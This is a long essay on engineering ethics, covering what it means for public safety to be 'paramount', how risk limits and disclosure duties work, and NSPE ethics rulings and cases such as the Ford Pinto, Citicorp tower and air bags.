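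They model engineering on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a cooperative activity with standards of excellence and goods that people can achieve only by doing it well. The chief good of engineering, on their account, is safe and efficient innovation that serves human well-being. People who train as engineers take on this aim along with the techniques, and so acquire role obligations, which are duties that come with a position. An engineer who identifies with her role then has reasons to care about safety that a salesman lacks.

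Ross and Athanassoulis support the claim that engineers have a special responsibility for safety with the example of the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose petrol tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind. They quote an anonymous Ford engineer, who said that his colleague Lou Tubben was so worried about the tanks that he asked his boss for permission to prepare a presentation on safer designs. The boss agreed and invited all the company's engineers, but only he and Tubben turned up. Ross and Athanassoulis argue that when we think about the Pinto, we excuse the sales staff as people doing their jobs but think the engineers failed. If so, we already believe that engineers have a special responsibility for safety. But it is just as natural to blame the managers who overruled the engineers, so our reactions to the case do not establish much about engineers in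 particular.

The Pinto case is also weak evidence that safety must come first. Ross and Athanassoulis say that Ford compared $137 million for a redesign with $49.5 million for compensating victims. Those figures come from a Ford memo about fuel leaks in rollovers, which covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks across the American industry. The memo valued each of 180 deaths at $200,000. Regulators today use $10 million, which is about $1.4 million in 1973 money. At that value, the deaths alone would have come to about $250 million, and the same calculation would have favoured the safer design. This doesn't address the objection that Ford should not have put a price on lives at all, but people who object only to the result can ask for a higher price.

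Ross and Athanassoulis reject the idea that engineers have a general obligation to "always and rigidly" put safety first, because engineers must balance it against other goals. A railway bridge in a busy city could always be stronger, but at some point the extra strength wastes money. They expect engineers to have the trained judgement to tell where that point lies. Jon Schmidt, a structural engineer, reaches a similar view in *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics* (2014). He thinks engineering ethics should depend less on rules and more on practical judgement, which people acquire through experience and mentoring.

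One part of their account comes closer to the safety-first view. Since an engineer usually cannot know who will be hurt, Ross and Athanassoulis say that she should ask whether any reasonable person could object to the risk. They think a good objection should probably be decisive. Saving a client money would rarely answer the objection of someone who gets none of the savings. But benefits still count under this test, because whether an objection is reasonable depends partly on how useful the project is.

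Other writers describe the purpose of engineering more broadly. Schmidt (2014), in *The End of Engineering*, asks what perfection would put each profession out of work. For doctors it would be perfect health, and for lawyers perfect justice. For engineers, Schmidt's answer is material well-being, which he wants them to pursue for everyone, not only a privileged group. The philosopher Charles Harris, quoted by Riley and Lambrinidou (2015) in *Canons against Cannons?*, similarly proposes "the material basis of human well-being or quality of life."

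If this is the purpose of engineering, safety is only part of it, since people also need water, power and transport. An engineer who turned down a village's first clean water supply because the pumping station might injure someone would fail to serve that purpose. Arguments from the purpose of engineering therefore support a strong duty of safety, but they count against putting safety first whenever a small danger brings a large benefit to the same people.

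It is also unclear that engineering has such an end. The philosopher Carl Mitcham notes that engineers are supposed to direct nature's power to human use and convenience, yet nothing in their education teaches them what is useful to humans. He compares engineering to medicine practiced by doctors with no expert knowledge of health. The analogy with the torturer also implies that a person who designs a bomb for use against civilians is not really an engineer, but most people would say that she is an engineer who does something wrong. Riley and Lambrinidou complain that engineering societies have said little about immoral military uses of engineering, whereas the American Psychological Association prohibited the use of psychological expertise in torture. So engineers may have to adopt an end before anyone can derive duties from it, which is close to Johnson's view.

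### Why not welfare or justice?

The paramountcy clause names the public's safety, health and welfare together and does not rank them, but in practice engineers have paid most attention to safety. PDH Academy (2014), which sells courses to licensed engineers, says that almost all discussion of the clause has dealt with immediate catastrophes, such as a collapsing building, and very little with welfare. Harris objects that the clause mainly tells engineers what to avoid. He argues that nobody joins a profession merely to avoid harming people, since the best way to do that would be to stay out of the profession.

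One reply is that safety is the part of the public's good that engineers know how to judge. Byrne reports Davis's argument that we should not blame engineers for ignoring the social effects of labour-saving machines, because they can only guess at them. Society has to deal with those effects through politics, with the help of statistics. Mitcham's point about engineers' education supports this reply, although he meant it as a criticism. Engineers know a lot about keeping a steel beam from failing. They typically divide its yield strength, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently, by 1.67 to set the load it may carry.

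However, the safety factor of 1.67 is partly a judgement about how much safety is enough. Schmidt says that engineers use such factors because they usually work, and a larger factor would work more often but cost more. Engineers know from their expertise how likely the beam is to fail, which is a good reason to make them responsible for finding and reporting dangers. But their expertise is no reason to think that a person's safety matters more to her than the rest of her welfare.

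A second reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Ross and Athanassoulis doubt that this always holds for risk, because some lost opportunities, such as a water supply, are very serious. So the case for putting safety ahead of a client's profit does not justify putting safety ahead of the public's other needs, and the usual wording of the clause does not require that.

Sustainability fits more easily under safety and health. Many of the people whom pollution or a warmer climate will harm are too young to have a say or are not yet born. They lack information and the chance to deliberate, so they are part of the public as Luegenbiehl and Davis define it. An engineer who can foresee harm to them already has a safety or health reason to prevent it. Damage to nature that harms no people needs a separate rule, such as the one in ICE's code.

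Riley and Lambrinidou want a larger change, arguing that the clause means little unless engineers ask who defines safety, health and welfare, and for whom. They borrow from the code of American social workers to propose canons under which engineers would challenge social injustice and give at least 5 per cent of their working hours to unpaid service. Engineers would also take no part in projects that privatise public goods. The two offer these canons as a thought experiment and support them with three cases.

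Two of the cases are violations of the clause as it stands. At the water utility in Washington, DC, scientists and engineers illegally threw out several high lead readings in 2001 and reported that the water met federal standards. The Washington Post exposed the contamination in 2004, and researchers later linked it to raised blood lead levels in hundreds, and possibly thousands, of young children. At the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, engineers received more than 260 complaints about General Motors cars that shut down while moving, but judged the evidence too weak to justify an investigation. People have since blamed a faulty ignition switch for 30 deaths. Engineers could see without a theory of justice that lead in drinking water and cars that stall in traffic were dangers to the public.

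Justice matters more in the third case, the Peace Bridge between Buffalo, New York, and Fort Erie, Ontario. About six million vehicles cross it each year, and one in three households in the poor neighbourhood beside the American customs plaza reports asthma. The bridge authority wanted to widen the approach. Residents expected more traffic and dirtier air, while most of the drivers who would save time lived elsewhere. If we counted only the total harm to health, fifty new asthma cases in that neighbourhood would be as bad as fifty spread across the state. Many people would think the first worse, because the same families already carry most of the burden.

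Engineers would find it hard to agree on canons as broad as the ones Riley and Lambrinidou propose. A code protects an engineer who refuses a job only if most of her colleagues would refuse it too, and engineers disagree about privatisation far more than about poisoned water. Riley and Lambrinidou answer that engineering already sides with people in power, and that this bias goes unnoticed because it is familiar. They may be right, but that does not make engineers any more likely to agree on the canons.

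Engineers who disagree about what justice requires could still agree on a narrower rule, that a colleague should not help to keep a project quiet until the people who will breathe its exhaust can no longer object. This rule would cover much of what went wrong in Buffalo. In 2014 the state's programme manager for the bridge projects, an engineer and former vice-president of ASCE, spoke of "a conscious decision not to kick sleeping dogs" and advised the authority not to celebrate the plans publicly until the time for legal challenges had passed.

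## How can safety come first when every project carries some risk?

Even with the better relief valve the engineer insisted on, the residents still faced a 0.2 per cent chance that the chlorine tank would burst over twenty years. She could have reduced that risk further with a second valve, a thicker tank or a site ten miles from the nearest house, but the paramountcy clause gave no guidance on where to stop.

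Schultheiss (2018), a transportation engineer licensed in 23 American states, asked in *How Many Deaths Does It Take to Question 'Standard Practice'?* what exactly NSPE's first canon means. He recalled that the canon had seemed abstract to him when he was young, and that his engineering classes had dealt with quantifiable problems, not ethical choices in design.

### Strict priority

Read strictly, "paramount" means ranking designs by safety first, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. Cost, speed and beauty would then matter only in choosing between equally safe designs.

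Suppose a town is planning a $40 million bridge that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of collapsing and killing 50 people. An extra $20 million of steel would halve that chance. Over a century, the steel would prevent 0.0025 expected deaths, at a cost of $8 billion for each life saved. An engineer who gives safety strict priority must ask for the steel, and then for another $20 million to reduce the risk further. If the town could save one life for every $10 million it spent on guard rails and pedestrian crossings, it would give up the chance to save about two lives each time it spent $20 million on the bridge instead.

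Giving safety strict priority over everything else would still allow some projects. A new bridge, for example, may be safer than the ferry people use now. But the rule would forbid anything that adds risk for the sake of another benefit, such as a footbridge to a waterfall, and no engineer could finish a design as long as spending more would make it safer.

For Luegenbiehl and Davis, putting the public first means ranking its interests above other people's. In one of their practice cases, an engineer learns that the president of her engineering society has been bribing officials. They argue that she may consider her profession's interests, her own or the president's only to choose between options that protect the public equally well. They do not list the public's own wish for a cheaper bridge among the interests to set aside, and an engineer could take it into account because the clause names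 the public's welfare as well as its safety.

This removes the absurdity when the people who cross the bridge also pay for it, but it is harder to apply when a company pays. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* (2019), a textbook chapter, points out that extra safety generally costs money and that taxpayers and customers cannot buy what they cannot afford. So the public may share in a company's savings. The chemical company might pass on its $50,000 through a lower price for chlorine, saving fractions of a penny for thousands of people who live nowhere near the tank. The clause does not settle whether an engineer should count this as public welfare or as the client's profit.

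Another strict reading protects each person separately, so nobody may expose anyone else to any risk. In a paper that Brumsen and Roeser published in *Research in Ethics and Engineering* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains why this is unworkable. Everyone has a right not to be killed by others. If that right also forbade every action with some chance of killing someone, nobody could drive through a town where anyone else lived. Letting people waive the right does not help much, because each person could then veto everyone else's car and coal fire. Hansson expects the result to be "a society of stalemates".

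### A fixed limit

Engineers could instead adopt a fixed limit that would also satisfy Davis's argument, and weigh the costs freely below it. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, comes close to this. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* describes its guidelines, which use the expected number of deaths a year. Above 0.01, or one death a century, there is a strong case for reducing the risk even if the dam will operate only for a short time. Between 0.01 and 0.001, the case is strong for a dam that will operate in the long term. Below 0.001, it is weaker but does not disappear. ASCE's review of the flooding after Hurricane Katrina discussed the same scale. Based on their historical record, the New Orleans flood defences carried a risk of about ten deaths a year, a thousand times the upper limit.

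A limit may be easy to check, but somebody has to choose the number, and Hansson doubts that any theory of rights can supply it. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed in 1974 that a tradition which counts stealing a pin as a violation of rights sets no minimum size for a harm. It would be odd for the same tradition to set a minimum probability. Hansson accepts that a slight chance of a great harm differs from a slight harm, but he thinks the limit would still have to come from outside the theory. This is a good objection to the view that the limit marks the point where rights begin, but a regulator who picks a number by convention, as legislators pick a speed limit, can admit that a slightly different number would have done as well.

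Confirming that a project meets its limit is also hard. Hansson found that the lifetime risks of death most often proposed as too small to be of concern were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Population studies reliably detect an increase only if it adds about a tenth to the existing risk. Lung cancer and heart disease each have a lifetime risk of roughly one in ten, so a pollutant could add a risk of about 1 in 100, a thousand times the higher limit, before a study would reliably detect it. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, and nobody can tell the five extra cases from chance. Engineers therefore have to estimate most small risks from calculations and tests, with a margin for error.

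Design codes do much of this for familiar work, but not for everything new, as with Thiokol's O-rings. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* describes a similar problem with the DC-10 airliner. In the 1970s several airlines found they could save about 200 hours of labour per DC-10 by removing the engine together with the pylon that joined it to the wing. The shortcut cracked the wing structure, and in 1979 an engine came off an American Airlines flight leaving Chicago and 273 people died. A limit on acceptable risk would have done little good unless somebody had first worked out how the new procedure could damage the wing.

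### A heavy weight in the balance

Engineers could also weigh safety against other goals but give it extra weight. Where regulators value each life at $10 million, an engineer could use $50 million. She would then insist on the better relief valve even if it cost $4 million more, because she would value the 0.09 expected deaths it prevents at $4.5 million, but she would never ask for the extra steel in the bridge. Safety would not be paramount in the dictionary sense, because a large enough saving could outweigh it, but such savings would be so rare that few clients would notice.

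Giving lives more weight than money does not help, however, when lives are at risk on both sides. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so minimising expected deaths means sending the repairman, however heavily lives are weighted against money. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

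The example is less clear than he suggests, because the neighbours have not agreed to their risk either, and about ten of them would die. It seems to matter that the manager can ask the repairman whether he is willing to go but has no time to ask the neighbours.

Hansson's other example, a polluting factory in Sweden, is more convincing. The whole country shares the economic benefits, while the people who live nearby bear all the health risk and get only a small part of the gains. Standard risk analysis compares the total risk with the total benefit and ignores how each is distributed. An engineer who gave safety five times the usual weight would oppose more of these factories, but people living near the ones she approved would still bear a risk mostly for other people's benefit.

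### Exchanging risks

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when other considerations can override it. A total benefit that exceeds the total risk is not enough, as the Swedish factory example shows. Requiring each person to gain from every separate risk would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the people he drives past. Hansson's answer, much like Ross and Athanassoulis's, is that drivers share both the risk and the benefit.

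This argument covers driving but not factories, because people usually bear different risks from different factories. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never use, but you use the product of a distant factory, and someone living near that one uses the product made near you. You are in effect exchanging risks with that person, and Hansson wants to allow this. But he sees that a system of such exchanges could benefit everyone and still be unjust. An upper class might lead protected lives while a lower class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

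Hansson's principle mainly changes what a company has to justify. In standard risk analysis, the company has to show that the benefits of its chlorine tank exceed the risks. The principle requires it to justify the risk to the particular woman who lives next to the tank, and benefits to other people alone are not enough.

An engineer choosing a valve would find Hansson's principle hard to apply because she cannot know whether her society distributes risks fairly. Almost any project could satisfy or violate it depending on what happens elsewhere. Brumsen and Roeser suggest investigating whether a decision procedure could guarantee that Hansson's condition is met, and Hansson calls the principle preliminary.

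### The ambient-risk rule

The ambient-risk rule is more modest, and a single engineer can apply it to a single job. The American philosopher Kenneth Kipnis proposed it in "Engineers Who Kill", a 1981 paper on the priority of public safety. His version refers to projects that degrade public safety rather than projects that raise risk, but it requires the same disclosure.

An engineer takes part in a project by signing the drawings, calculating the loads, testing the valves or writing a reassuring summary for the planning board. An engineer who designed a standard pump ten years ago does not take part in every plant that later uses one bought from a catalogue. A reasonable test is whether the engineer knows what the project is and is contributing to it.

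To "degrade" safety is to leave people less safe than they were, however good the design. A well-built chemical plant still degrades its neighbors' safety if it replaces an empty field. So the chlorine company's engineer would have to make sure the residents could find out about the tank whichever relief valve the company bought, because even the better valve leaves them with a new risk. But an engineer who replaces a worn valve on an old tank with a slightly better one does not degrade safety, even if a much better one would have cost only a little more. The rule does not require her to reduce an existing risk.

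The "ambient level" is the hardest part of the rule to define, because a risk can rise on one street while it falls across the county.

Information is "generally available" if the people at risk can find it without special permission. A figure in a confidential appendix does not count, and a report in a county office counts for little if nobody knows it exists. *Engineering Ethics: An Industrial Perspective* requires engineers to tell their supervisors about risks, so that the public can learn of any risks the design does not remove. Kipnis's rule is stricter, because even after telling her supervisor, an engineer must stop work if the supervisor keeps the information secret. *Ethics Is Not Enough* argues that three influential American cases together suggest a duty of public disclosure.

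The rule requires disclosure but not consent. The residents may read about the tank and oppose it at a public meeting, and the engineer may build it anyway without breaking the rule. Disclosure gives them a chance to object, sue, vote or move before the tank is full.

A duty to publish risk estimates can be strict and still practical because the task is finite and usually cheap. An engineer can put this duty ahead of every client's wishes and still build bridges. A duty to put safety ahead of everything else would have no end, because engineers can always spend more money on safety.

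But the rule is too weak on its own. A developer who announces that his dam has a one-in-ten chance each year of flooding the valley satisfies the rule, yet no engineer should build that dam. The rule therefore also needs a limit on risk, and it works better as an addition to the other readings of "paramount" than as a replacement for them.

### A gas depot

Suppose a company wants to build a gas depot near a town. The depot would give each of 20,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, or 0.02 expected deaths a year in total. It would also end the tanker trips that now cause 0.05 expected deaths a year across the county. Over forty years, the depot would cause 0.8 expected deaths and prevent two.

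If the county has 500,000 people and the tankers endanger them all equally, each person now has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of being killed by a tanker. The depot would remove that risk for everyone, making 480,000 people safer, but it would expose the neighbours to a new risk ten times as large.

An engineer who gives strict priority to the total number of lives saved must build the depot, while one who gives strict priority to each person's safety must refuse. An engineer who weighs safety against other goods will build it however much weight she gives to safety, because it saves more lives than it takes. Hansson's answer depends on what the neighbours get in return and whether other towns are taking their share of such hazards.

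Whether a project meets a fixed limit depends on how engineers measure the risk. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 7 in 100,000 over a seventy-year life. That exceeds the 1-in-100,000 limit, though a few proposals would allow as much as 1 in 10,000. The total of 0.02 deaths a year is twice the level at which the Bureau of Reclamation sees a strong case for acting on a dam even in the short term. The bureau did not write its scale for gas depots, but the comparison shows that a risk can look tiny for each person and large for the town.

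Under the ambient-risk rule, the engineer may help to build the depot if the neighbours can find out that their risk will rise. The engineer should assess the neighbours' risk separately, even if the company argues that ambient risk should be measured across the county, where it will fall. The people whose risk is rising need the information, and if the company can choose the area, it can hide almost any hazard in an average.

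She also needs to know who the tankers are killing. If they run mostly through the neighbours' streets, and half of the expected deaths occur there, each neighbour already has a yearly risk of 1.25 in a million. The depot would then make the neighbours slightly safer too, so the rule would not apply.

The totals also don't show how the deaths would occur. Tanker crashes kill one or two people at a time, whereas the depot's risk might consist of a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 200. Over forty years, the depot would have a 0.4 per cent chance of exploding, and otherwise it would kill nobody. Hansson argues that averages are a good guide when the events are numerous. If a seat-belt law reduces expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, the actual number of deaths will fall by about 100. The average doesn't predict the outcome for a single depot in this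 way. He sees no compelling reason to follow it in a one-off case, unless the case belongs to a large group of decisions that people have agreed to make by averages. County officials who make hundreds of decisions about roads, pipelines and depots could reasonably adopt such a policy. The neighbours have less reason to accept it because they live beside only one depot.

Disclosure can also lead to deaths. If objections delay the depot by two years, the tankers will cause 0.1 expected deaths that the depot would have prevented, while its neighbours will avoid 0.04. An engineer who kept quiet to reduce the total would be relying on estimates that nobody outside the company had been able to check, and an error in them could easily exceed the 0.06 deaths she hoped to prevent.

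### The baseline

The simplest baseline for ambient risk is today's level, but that level changes with every project. If ten companies build depots near the town one after another, each can truthfully announce an increase of one in a million, while the neighbours' risk rises by ten in a million in total. A limit on each project also lets small increases add up. Engineers could address this by reporting the total increase since a fixed date as well as the latest addition.

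Using today's level of risk as the standard is also unfair to people who are already badly off. By that standard, a company that replaces a filthy plant with a slightly cleaner one has made nothing worse, so nobody has to tell the neighbours how dangerous the new plant is. Asthma is already common in the neighbourhood beside the Peace Bridge, so the present air there is a poor standard for what residents should have to breathe.

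Another baseline is the risk that people would face without any engineering. Almost any waterworks is an improvement on cholera and spring floods, so this baseline would excuse nearly everything that brings a large benefit. It makes more sense for a hazard like radiation, which occurs naturally at measurable levels, but even there people disagree about how much extra matters. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an American body for radiation specialists, advised against numerical estimates of risk for anyone receiving less than 5 rem in a year, or 10 rem in a lifetime, above the natural background, on the grounds that nobody could detect any harm at those doses. Hansson calls this untenable, since an undetectable risk can still be a thousand times larger than one that people would usually accept.

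Risk also changes over time, and the best baseline for a particular project is probably what would happen without it. Suppose a refinery's owner plans to close it in five years, and an engineer designs repairs that will keep it running for twenty-five. The repairs leave the neighbours' risk at today's level but expose them to it for twenty more years. Judging a project against what would happen without it requires a forecast, though, and a client can always defend a project by forecasting that someone else would have built something worse.

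Sometimes the estimate of a risk changes when the project does not. Engineers designed the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in the 1960s. In 2008 an internal report suggested that it might face much stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis than they had considered, but the plant's managers did not accept this as realistic, according to *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk*. Nobody had made the plant more dangerous that year, but the people nearby were living with a larger risk than they had been told about. The ambient-risk rule covers such cases only if running an existing plant counts as taking part in a project and a higher estimate counts as information about degraded safety. Both extensions seem to fit the spirit of the rule, because people cannot object to a risk they have never heard of, whether it is old or new.

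### Air bags

Air bags reduced total deaths in the United States but put some people at greater risk. Regulators wanted them to protect adults who did not wear seat belts, so early bags inflated with great force. That force could kill a small child in the front seat or a short driver who sat close to the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that by November 1997 air bags had saved about 2,600 people. It had also confirmed that they had killed 87 people, including 49 children.

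Airbags saved thirty lives for each one lost, which would satisfy an engineer who looked only at the total. But many of the people saved could have protected themselves by wearing a seat belt, while young children were put in danger for little benefit. That is hard to defend as fair. A driver of average height fared much better, since an airbag was far more likely to save her than to injure her.

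The agency told parents to put children in the back seat, and in November 1997 it issued a rule that let dealers and repair shops install air bag on-off switches, starting in January 1998, for owners who had its permission. Owners had to certify that they had read the agency's brochure about the risks and that they or someone else who used the car belonged to a group in particular danger, such as drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel or children who had to ride in front. Carmakers also introduced less forceful bags, and deaths from air bags became rare. The agency estimated that frontal air bags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

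The ambient-risk rule would have required the air bag warnings but not the switch that let owners act on them. The switch was easy to provide because one family could turn off its own air bag without affecting anyone else's, but the gas company cannot shut down its depot for one worried household and keep it running for the rest of the county.

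## What must an engineer do when a project adds risk, and do engineers do it?

The engineer designing the gas depot may tell the company that the depot's neighbours need to see the risk figures, and the company may refuse to release them. The NSPE and ASCE codes cover the wider situation in which a client or employer overrules an engineer's judgement and people may get hurt, but they have no rule specifically for this one.

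### When a client overrules the engineer

If a client or employer overrules an engineer "under circumstances that endanger life or property", NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires her to notify that client or employer and any other appropriate authority. She may approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. If the client insists on plans that do not, she must refuse to sign them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

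The cheaper relief valve met every standard, and the present rule on signing plans mentions only standards, so it would not stop an engineer from approving the valve today. An older version, quoted in NSPE's *City Engineer* (1988), might have, because it barred engineers from signing plans that were not "of a design safe to the public health and welfare". An engineer who objects to the valve now has to rely on the first canon and on her duty to notify an authority when a client overrules her.

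ASCE made a similar change. In 2017 it still told members to approve only design documents that were safe for the public and met accepted standards. Under the 2020 code, members may sign only work they have prepared, reviewed or supervised, and that rule does not mention safety. If a client overrules them in a way that may endanger the public, they must explain the consequences to the client. They must also report misconduct to the authorities where the public's safety requires it, but a company that buys a lawful valve may not have committed misconduct. The duty to protect the public still overrides everything else in the code, but the code does not make clear whether a member should call the fire department.

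Withdrawing is not always the right last step. NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* recounts a 1984 case in which an engineer told a client that construction would be dangerous without a full-time representative on site. The client thought this too expensive, and the engineer carried on without objecting. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review ruled that he should have insisted on the representative or refused to continue.

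A government engineer who quits, however, may leave no one to oppose a dangerous project. In NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* (1992), a state environmental agency orders an engineer to draw up a construction permit for a power plant and "avoid any hang-ups" over technical issues. He believes the plant will break federal air pollution standards unless it has scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, but his superior thinks mixing limestone with the coal will be enough. The engineer refuses, and the department issues the permit anyway. The board ruled that he was right to refuse and that it would have been wrong to withdraw, because engineers should stand their ground when they think the public is in danger. The opinion is not wholly consistent, since it also approves of his decision to dissociate himself from further work on the project.

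### Confidentiality and the proper authority

An engineer who goes to the authorities usually has to reveal something her client wanted to keep private. One rule in the NSPE code forbids engineers to disclose confidential information about a client's business without consent, and it lists no exceptions. But another rule permits disclosure that the law or the code itself authorises or requires.

The board had to reconcile the two rules in a 1989 case. The owner of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building planned to sell it "as is" and hired an engineer to inspect the structure, agreeing with him that the report would stay confidential. The engineer found the structure sound, but the owner confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated codes. The engineer was not an expert in either field, but he realised that the defects could injure the tenants and told the owner so. He mentioned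 the conversation briefly in his report and told nobody else.

The board ruled that it was unethical not to report the violations to the public authorities. It called confidentiality a significant obligation but held that public safety "must take precedence", because the code uses the word "paramount" for safety alone. On this reading, the code requires the engineer to notify an authority, and that requirement releases him from his promise of confidentiality.

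*City Engineer* describes an engineer who did tell people about a risk. She runs public works for a medium-sized city, where food processing plants send large amounts of vegetable waste into the sewers during the canning season, which overlaps the rainy season. She warns the city administrator that the disposal plant and its ponds will not have enough capacity. He replies that "we will face the problem when it comes" and orders her to discuss it only with him. She raises it privately with members of the city council. The administrator then puts a technician in charge of the system, places her on probation and threatens to dismiss her if she mentions the matter again. She continues to advise the technician in secret. That winter heavy storms fill the ponds, and the city must either release waste water into the river or let the ponds overflow into it. State law requires a report to the state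 water pollution authority.

The board ruled that telling the administrator and some of the council had not met her obligations. After several failed attempts, she should have known that the proper authorities were state officials, and by not telling them she had become something like an "accessory". She should have reported the problem to them once she was reasonably sure that the city would not act and judged that the public was probably in danger.

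This ruling is demanding, but the board does not always require engineers to go over their superiors' heads. In NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, a city engineer recommends widening 11-foot traffic lanes to 12 feet to meet current standards, and the city council votes to keep them as they are. The board concluded that he must warn the council of the danger and of the breach of federal and state standards, and must not sign drawings that fail to meet those standards unless he gets an exception. It did not require him to report the council to anyone. The board did not explain the difference, which may be that the city with the overflowing ponds had repeatedly ignored the law or that narrow lanes seemed less dangerous.

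Engineers have to do even less when the risk is disputed. In another NSPE opinion, an electrical engineer wanted to put steel mesh in new houses near high-voltage lines because some research links the lines' magnetic fields to childhood leukaemia, but the developer refused to pay. The board said the engineer had done enough by raising his concern with his employer and the developer, since scientists disagreed about the danger and no accepted standard existed. He could continue or decline further work.

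All of these warnings go to clients, employers or officials. The tenants in the apartment building may never hear about the wiring unless an inspector acts, and people who swim in the river learn about the ponds only if the state tells them. The ambient-risk rule requires more than this, because people at risk must be able to find the information for themselves. Warning an authority sometimes makes that possible, for instance if the building department opens its files to the public, but the authority can also keep the warning quiet.

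### The Citicorp tower

The Citicorp Center in New York is the best-known case of officials and engineers together keeping a danger quiet. NSPE's *Engineering Innovation, Risk Discovery, and Ethical Reflection* (2026) describes the case. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the 59-storey tower on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side instead of one at each corner. Diagonal braces carried the loads inward to the columns, and a 400-ton weight near the roof reduced the tower's swaying.

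The builders finished the tower in late 1977. In June 1978 a student's questions led LeMessurier to check the effect of wind striking the building at 45 degrees to its faces. He found that it raised the stress in some members by about 40 per cent. He also learned that some joints he had designed as full welds had bolts instead, which made them weaker. Certain winds could have brought the tower down.

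LeMessurier told Citicorp's leaders, and insurers, emergency planners and the city's building officials joined the repair effort. Workers strengthened the joints at night and replaced the interior finishes so that tenants could use their offices by day. Planners prepared for an emergency in high winds. Hurricane Ella threatened the city during the repairs but did not make landfall. The public did not learn what had happened until 1995, when The New Yorker published an account.

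The best defence of the secrecy is that the danger came almost entirely from storms. Forecasters can usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, so the planners could have told people to leave when one approached and spared them months of fear. An early announcement might have caused a panic, and it would not have sped up the repairs to the joints.

That defence depends on an untested evacuation plan that the people it covered had never heard of. If a wind strong enough to destroy the tower comes once in twenty years, the chance of one during a three-month repair is about 1.3 per cent, and higher in hurricane season. This is not far below the 2 per cent chance that the cheaper relief valve would cause a burst over twenty years, and a collapse would have threatened far more people. Some tenants would probably have moved their staff out for the summer if they had known. The people who judged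 that publicity would do more harm than good included the bank that owned the tower and the engineer who had designed it, both of whom had a lot to lose from it. Secrecy also kept a lesson about wind and bolted joints from other engineers for seventeen years.

NSPE's board considered a hypothetical case very like this one in *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. A structural engineer promptly reports his own mistake and designs the repair, which the board called commendable. The client and architect want secrecy, and the city engineer goes along with them despite worrying about the office workers' right to know. The board ruled that both engineers had acted unethically. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim but would not allow them to withhold critical information from thousands of people for months. The structural engineer should have told his client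 that he would inform the authorities unless the client promptly did so, with help from a public relations firm if necessary.

This ruling comes closest to the ambient-risk rule. An official already knew about the danger, but the board still thought that the people in and around the building had a claim to the information. The same reasoning counts against the secrecy at the Citicorp tower. The repairs there finished without incident partly by luck, because few severe storms struck during the work.

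### Do engineers do what the codes ask?

*Trained to Disengage*, by the University of Michigan sociologist Erin Cech, tracks concern for the public among 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith and Olin. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much three things mattered to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The average fell from 4.35 in the first year to 3.89 in the third. They also rated from 1 to 4 how much they personally cared about aims such as improving society and helping people in need, and that average fell from 2.90 to 2.72 by the fourth year.

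Students' ratings fell least on the question closest to the paramountcy clause, the one about professional and ethical responsibilities, which dropped from 4.31 to 4.19. More than half of the total decline came from the question about how people use machines. A student may also give a lower rating because she has learned what employers reward, even if she cares as much as before.

Cech blames the programmes, because students who saw less emphasis on ethics and policy in their first year lost more of their concern. But her models explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much students changed, and she had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who might have changed in the same way. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech later followed 326 people until 18 months after graduation. More than half had attended MIT, which is not a typical engineering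 school. She argues that engineers learn to treat social questions as separate from "real" engineering, and she told NSPE that "cold-hearted people" were not the explanation. Neither study measured how participants behaved when a client wanted something dangerous.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) came a little closer to measuring conduct in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

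The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the researchers split the 168 participants evenly and half of the control group chose the ethical option in a scenario, the experiment could reliably detect an effect in that scenario only if the code raised the share to about 70 per cent or more. Participants also answered alone, with no manager pressing them. Davis argues that an engineer needs the code mainly when she refuses to do something and wants her colleagues to back her, and the experiment did not test that situation. The result still counts against the hope that reading a code is enough to change people's choices.

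In a more encouraging side result, participants who knew of a news story about a particular kind of misconduct were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

*Learning to prioritize the public good*, published in 2024, draws on a survey that asked a representative sample of engineers working in the United States about their own experiences. Nearly a third said that nobody had ever trained them in their responsibilities to the public. Goldenkoff and Cech give more figures from the survey in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* More than a quarter of the over 500 respondents had faced an ethical situation at work that concerned them. Engineers with formal training in ethics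 and public welfare were 30 per cent more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue and 52 per cent more likely to have acted on one.

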